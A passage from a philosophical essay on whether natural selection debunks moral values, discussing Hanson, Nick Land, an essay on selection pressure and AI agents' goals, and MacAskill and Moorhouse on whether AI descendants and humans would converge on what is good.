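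This view has considerable merit. A rule about agreements that has survived 1,000 rounds of competition probably solves some problem, even if no living agent knows which. An agent that deletes the rule because it can't see its purpose may soon face that problem. Values also have no effect once nobody holds them. If a community cares about animals but each generation is half the size of the last, after five generations it will be about 3 per cent of its original size. If its members want animals to have defenders in the future, they have a reason, by their own standards, to change the habits that are shrinking the community.

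A debunker can accept all of this. Survival is evidence that a value helped its holders in the conditions they faced, and the takers could offer the same evidence for their values. The shrinking community has a reason to change how it lives so that its concern for animals survives, but that doesn't give it a reason to drop the concern in order to survive. Hanson worries about which cultures last, and one can share that worry without thinking that lasting makes a culture's morality true.

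The philosopher Nick Land takes a harsher view in *Xenosystems*, a collection of blog posts written mostly between 2013 and 2016, according to First Things' *A Primer on Neo-Reaction*. Land writes that "everything of value has been built in Hell", meaning that only the relentless culling of populations has produced anything complex or worth having. On this view, humans can't judge evolution from the outside, because evolution produced them.

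*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* applies Land's ideas to AI. It argues that in nature, things that began as means become ends, and that intelligence is the most useful means. An agent that wants only paperclips has to work out again what counts as a paperclip whenever its understanding of physics changes, which uses resources. Agents that value intelligence for its own sake don't have to do this, so they should tend to win. The author grants that human morality doesn't follow from this argument, and that such agents may not care whether humans survive. A reader's comment offers ants as a counterexample, because swarms of simple agents that need few resources to copy themselves might beat clever ones. The author replies that ants aren't competing for control of the future.

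If the essay is right about which agents win, those agents would value intelligence because valuing it helped their ancestors win, which is the debunker's causal premise. Land and Street both start from the view that selection thoroughly shaped human values. But if nobody can stand outside evolution to condemn it, approving of it from outside is equally impossible. And even if culling produced everything humans value, more culling would not necessarily produce more of it.

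In another of Land's arguments, someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him far more intelligent but may change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks that refusing the pill means trusting something above intelligence, and that nobody can defend the refusal without relying on thought. But Gandhi could look for a safer way to become more intelligent. He can also rely on thought to make a decision without valuing thought above everything else, just as a traveller can use a map to get home without caring more about maps than about home.

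### Would AI descendants agree about what is good?

If agents from many lineages came to hold the same values, a realist might take their agreement as a sign that those values are true. Forethought asks whether people with power in the future would come to understand what is good and want to promote it because it is good. In the *Better Futures* series (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that AI systems running a society might also come to understand what is good and want to promote it for that reason.

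The essay argues that widespread agreement of this kind is unlikely. People today agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, and partly because people have done very little moral reflection. More reflection could drive their views apart, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. If moral realism is true, the correct view may seem so alien that people won't act on it even if they come to believe it. If realism is false, there is little reason for different people to reach exactly the same view. Even two people who both want to maximise pleasure might disagree about which experiences are best.

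MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt the popular middle position that humans would converge with one another but not with AI systems or aliens. They think shared human preferences are too weak to lead everyone to the same detailed view. In their view, either something about the world, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, leads many kinds of mind towards the truth, or humans won't agree among themselves either. This is another form of the symmetry between humans and AI descendants. It gives human reflection no special standing, but it leaves some hope that humans could reason with the agents.

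Selection complicates this hope. The essay suggests that competition might favour altruists, who may save more because they want to help people in the future, and so gain a growing share of the world's wealth. But competition would also favour anyone else patient enough to save, including egoists and followers of a misguided ideology. The essay also warns that competition could determine the future even if nearly everyone held the same moral view. The authors put more hope in trade between people with different values, though they worry that some groups would use threats to extract concessions.

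Selection can also make agreement weaker evidence. Suppose ten lineages with different founders all conclude that growth is good. If each reasons independently and has a 60 per cent chance of being right, their agreement is 58 times as likely if growth is good as if it isn't. An observer who began undecided should become 98 per cent confident. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that competition would have pushed all ten to this conclusion whether or not it is true, the ratio falls to about 1.6, and the observer should be only 61 per cent confident. Such a small chance matters because ten independent reasoners of this quality would rarely all agree.

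Agreement on a value is better evidence when competition selects against that value. If all ten lineages concluded that they owed something to wild animals, and lost copies because of it, competition would poorly explain their agreement. The observer would still have to check that no extinct lineages had disagreed, and that the ten hadn't all learned their concern from the same human books. If they had learned it from those books, the observer would again have to ask how humans came to have it.
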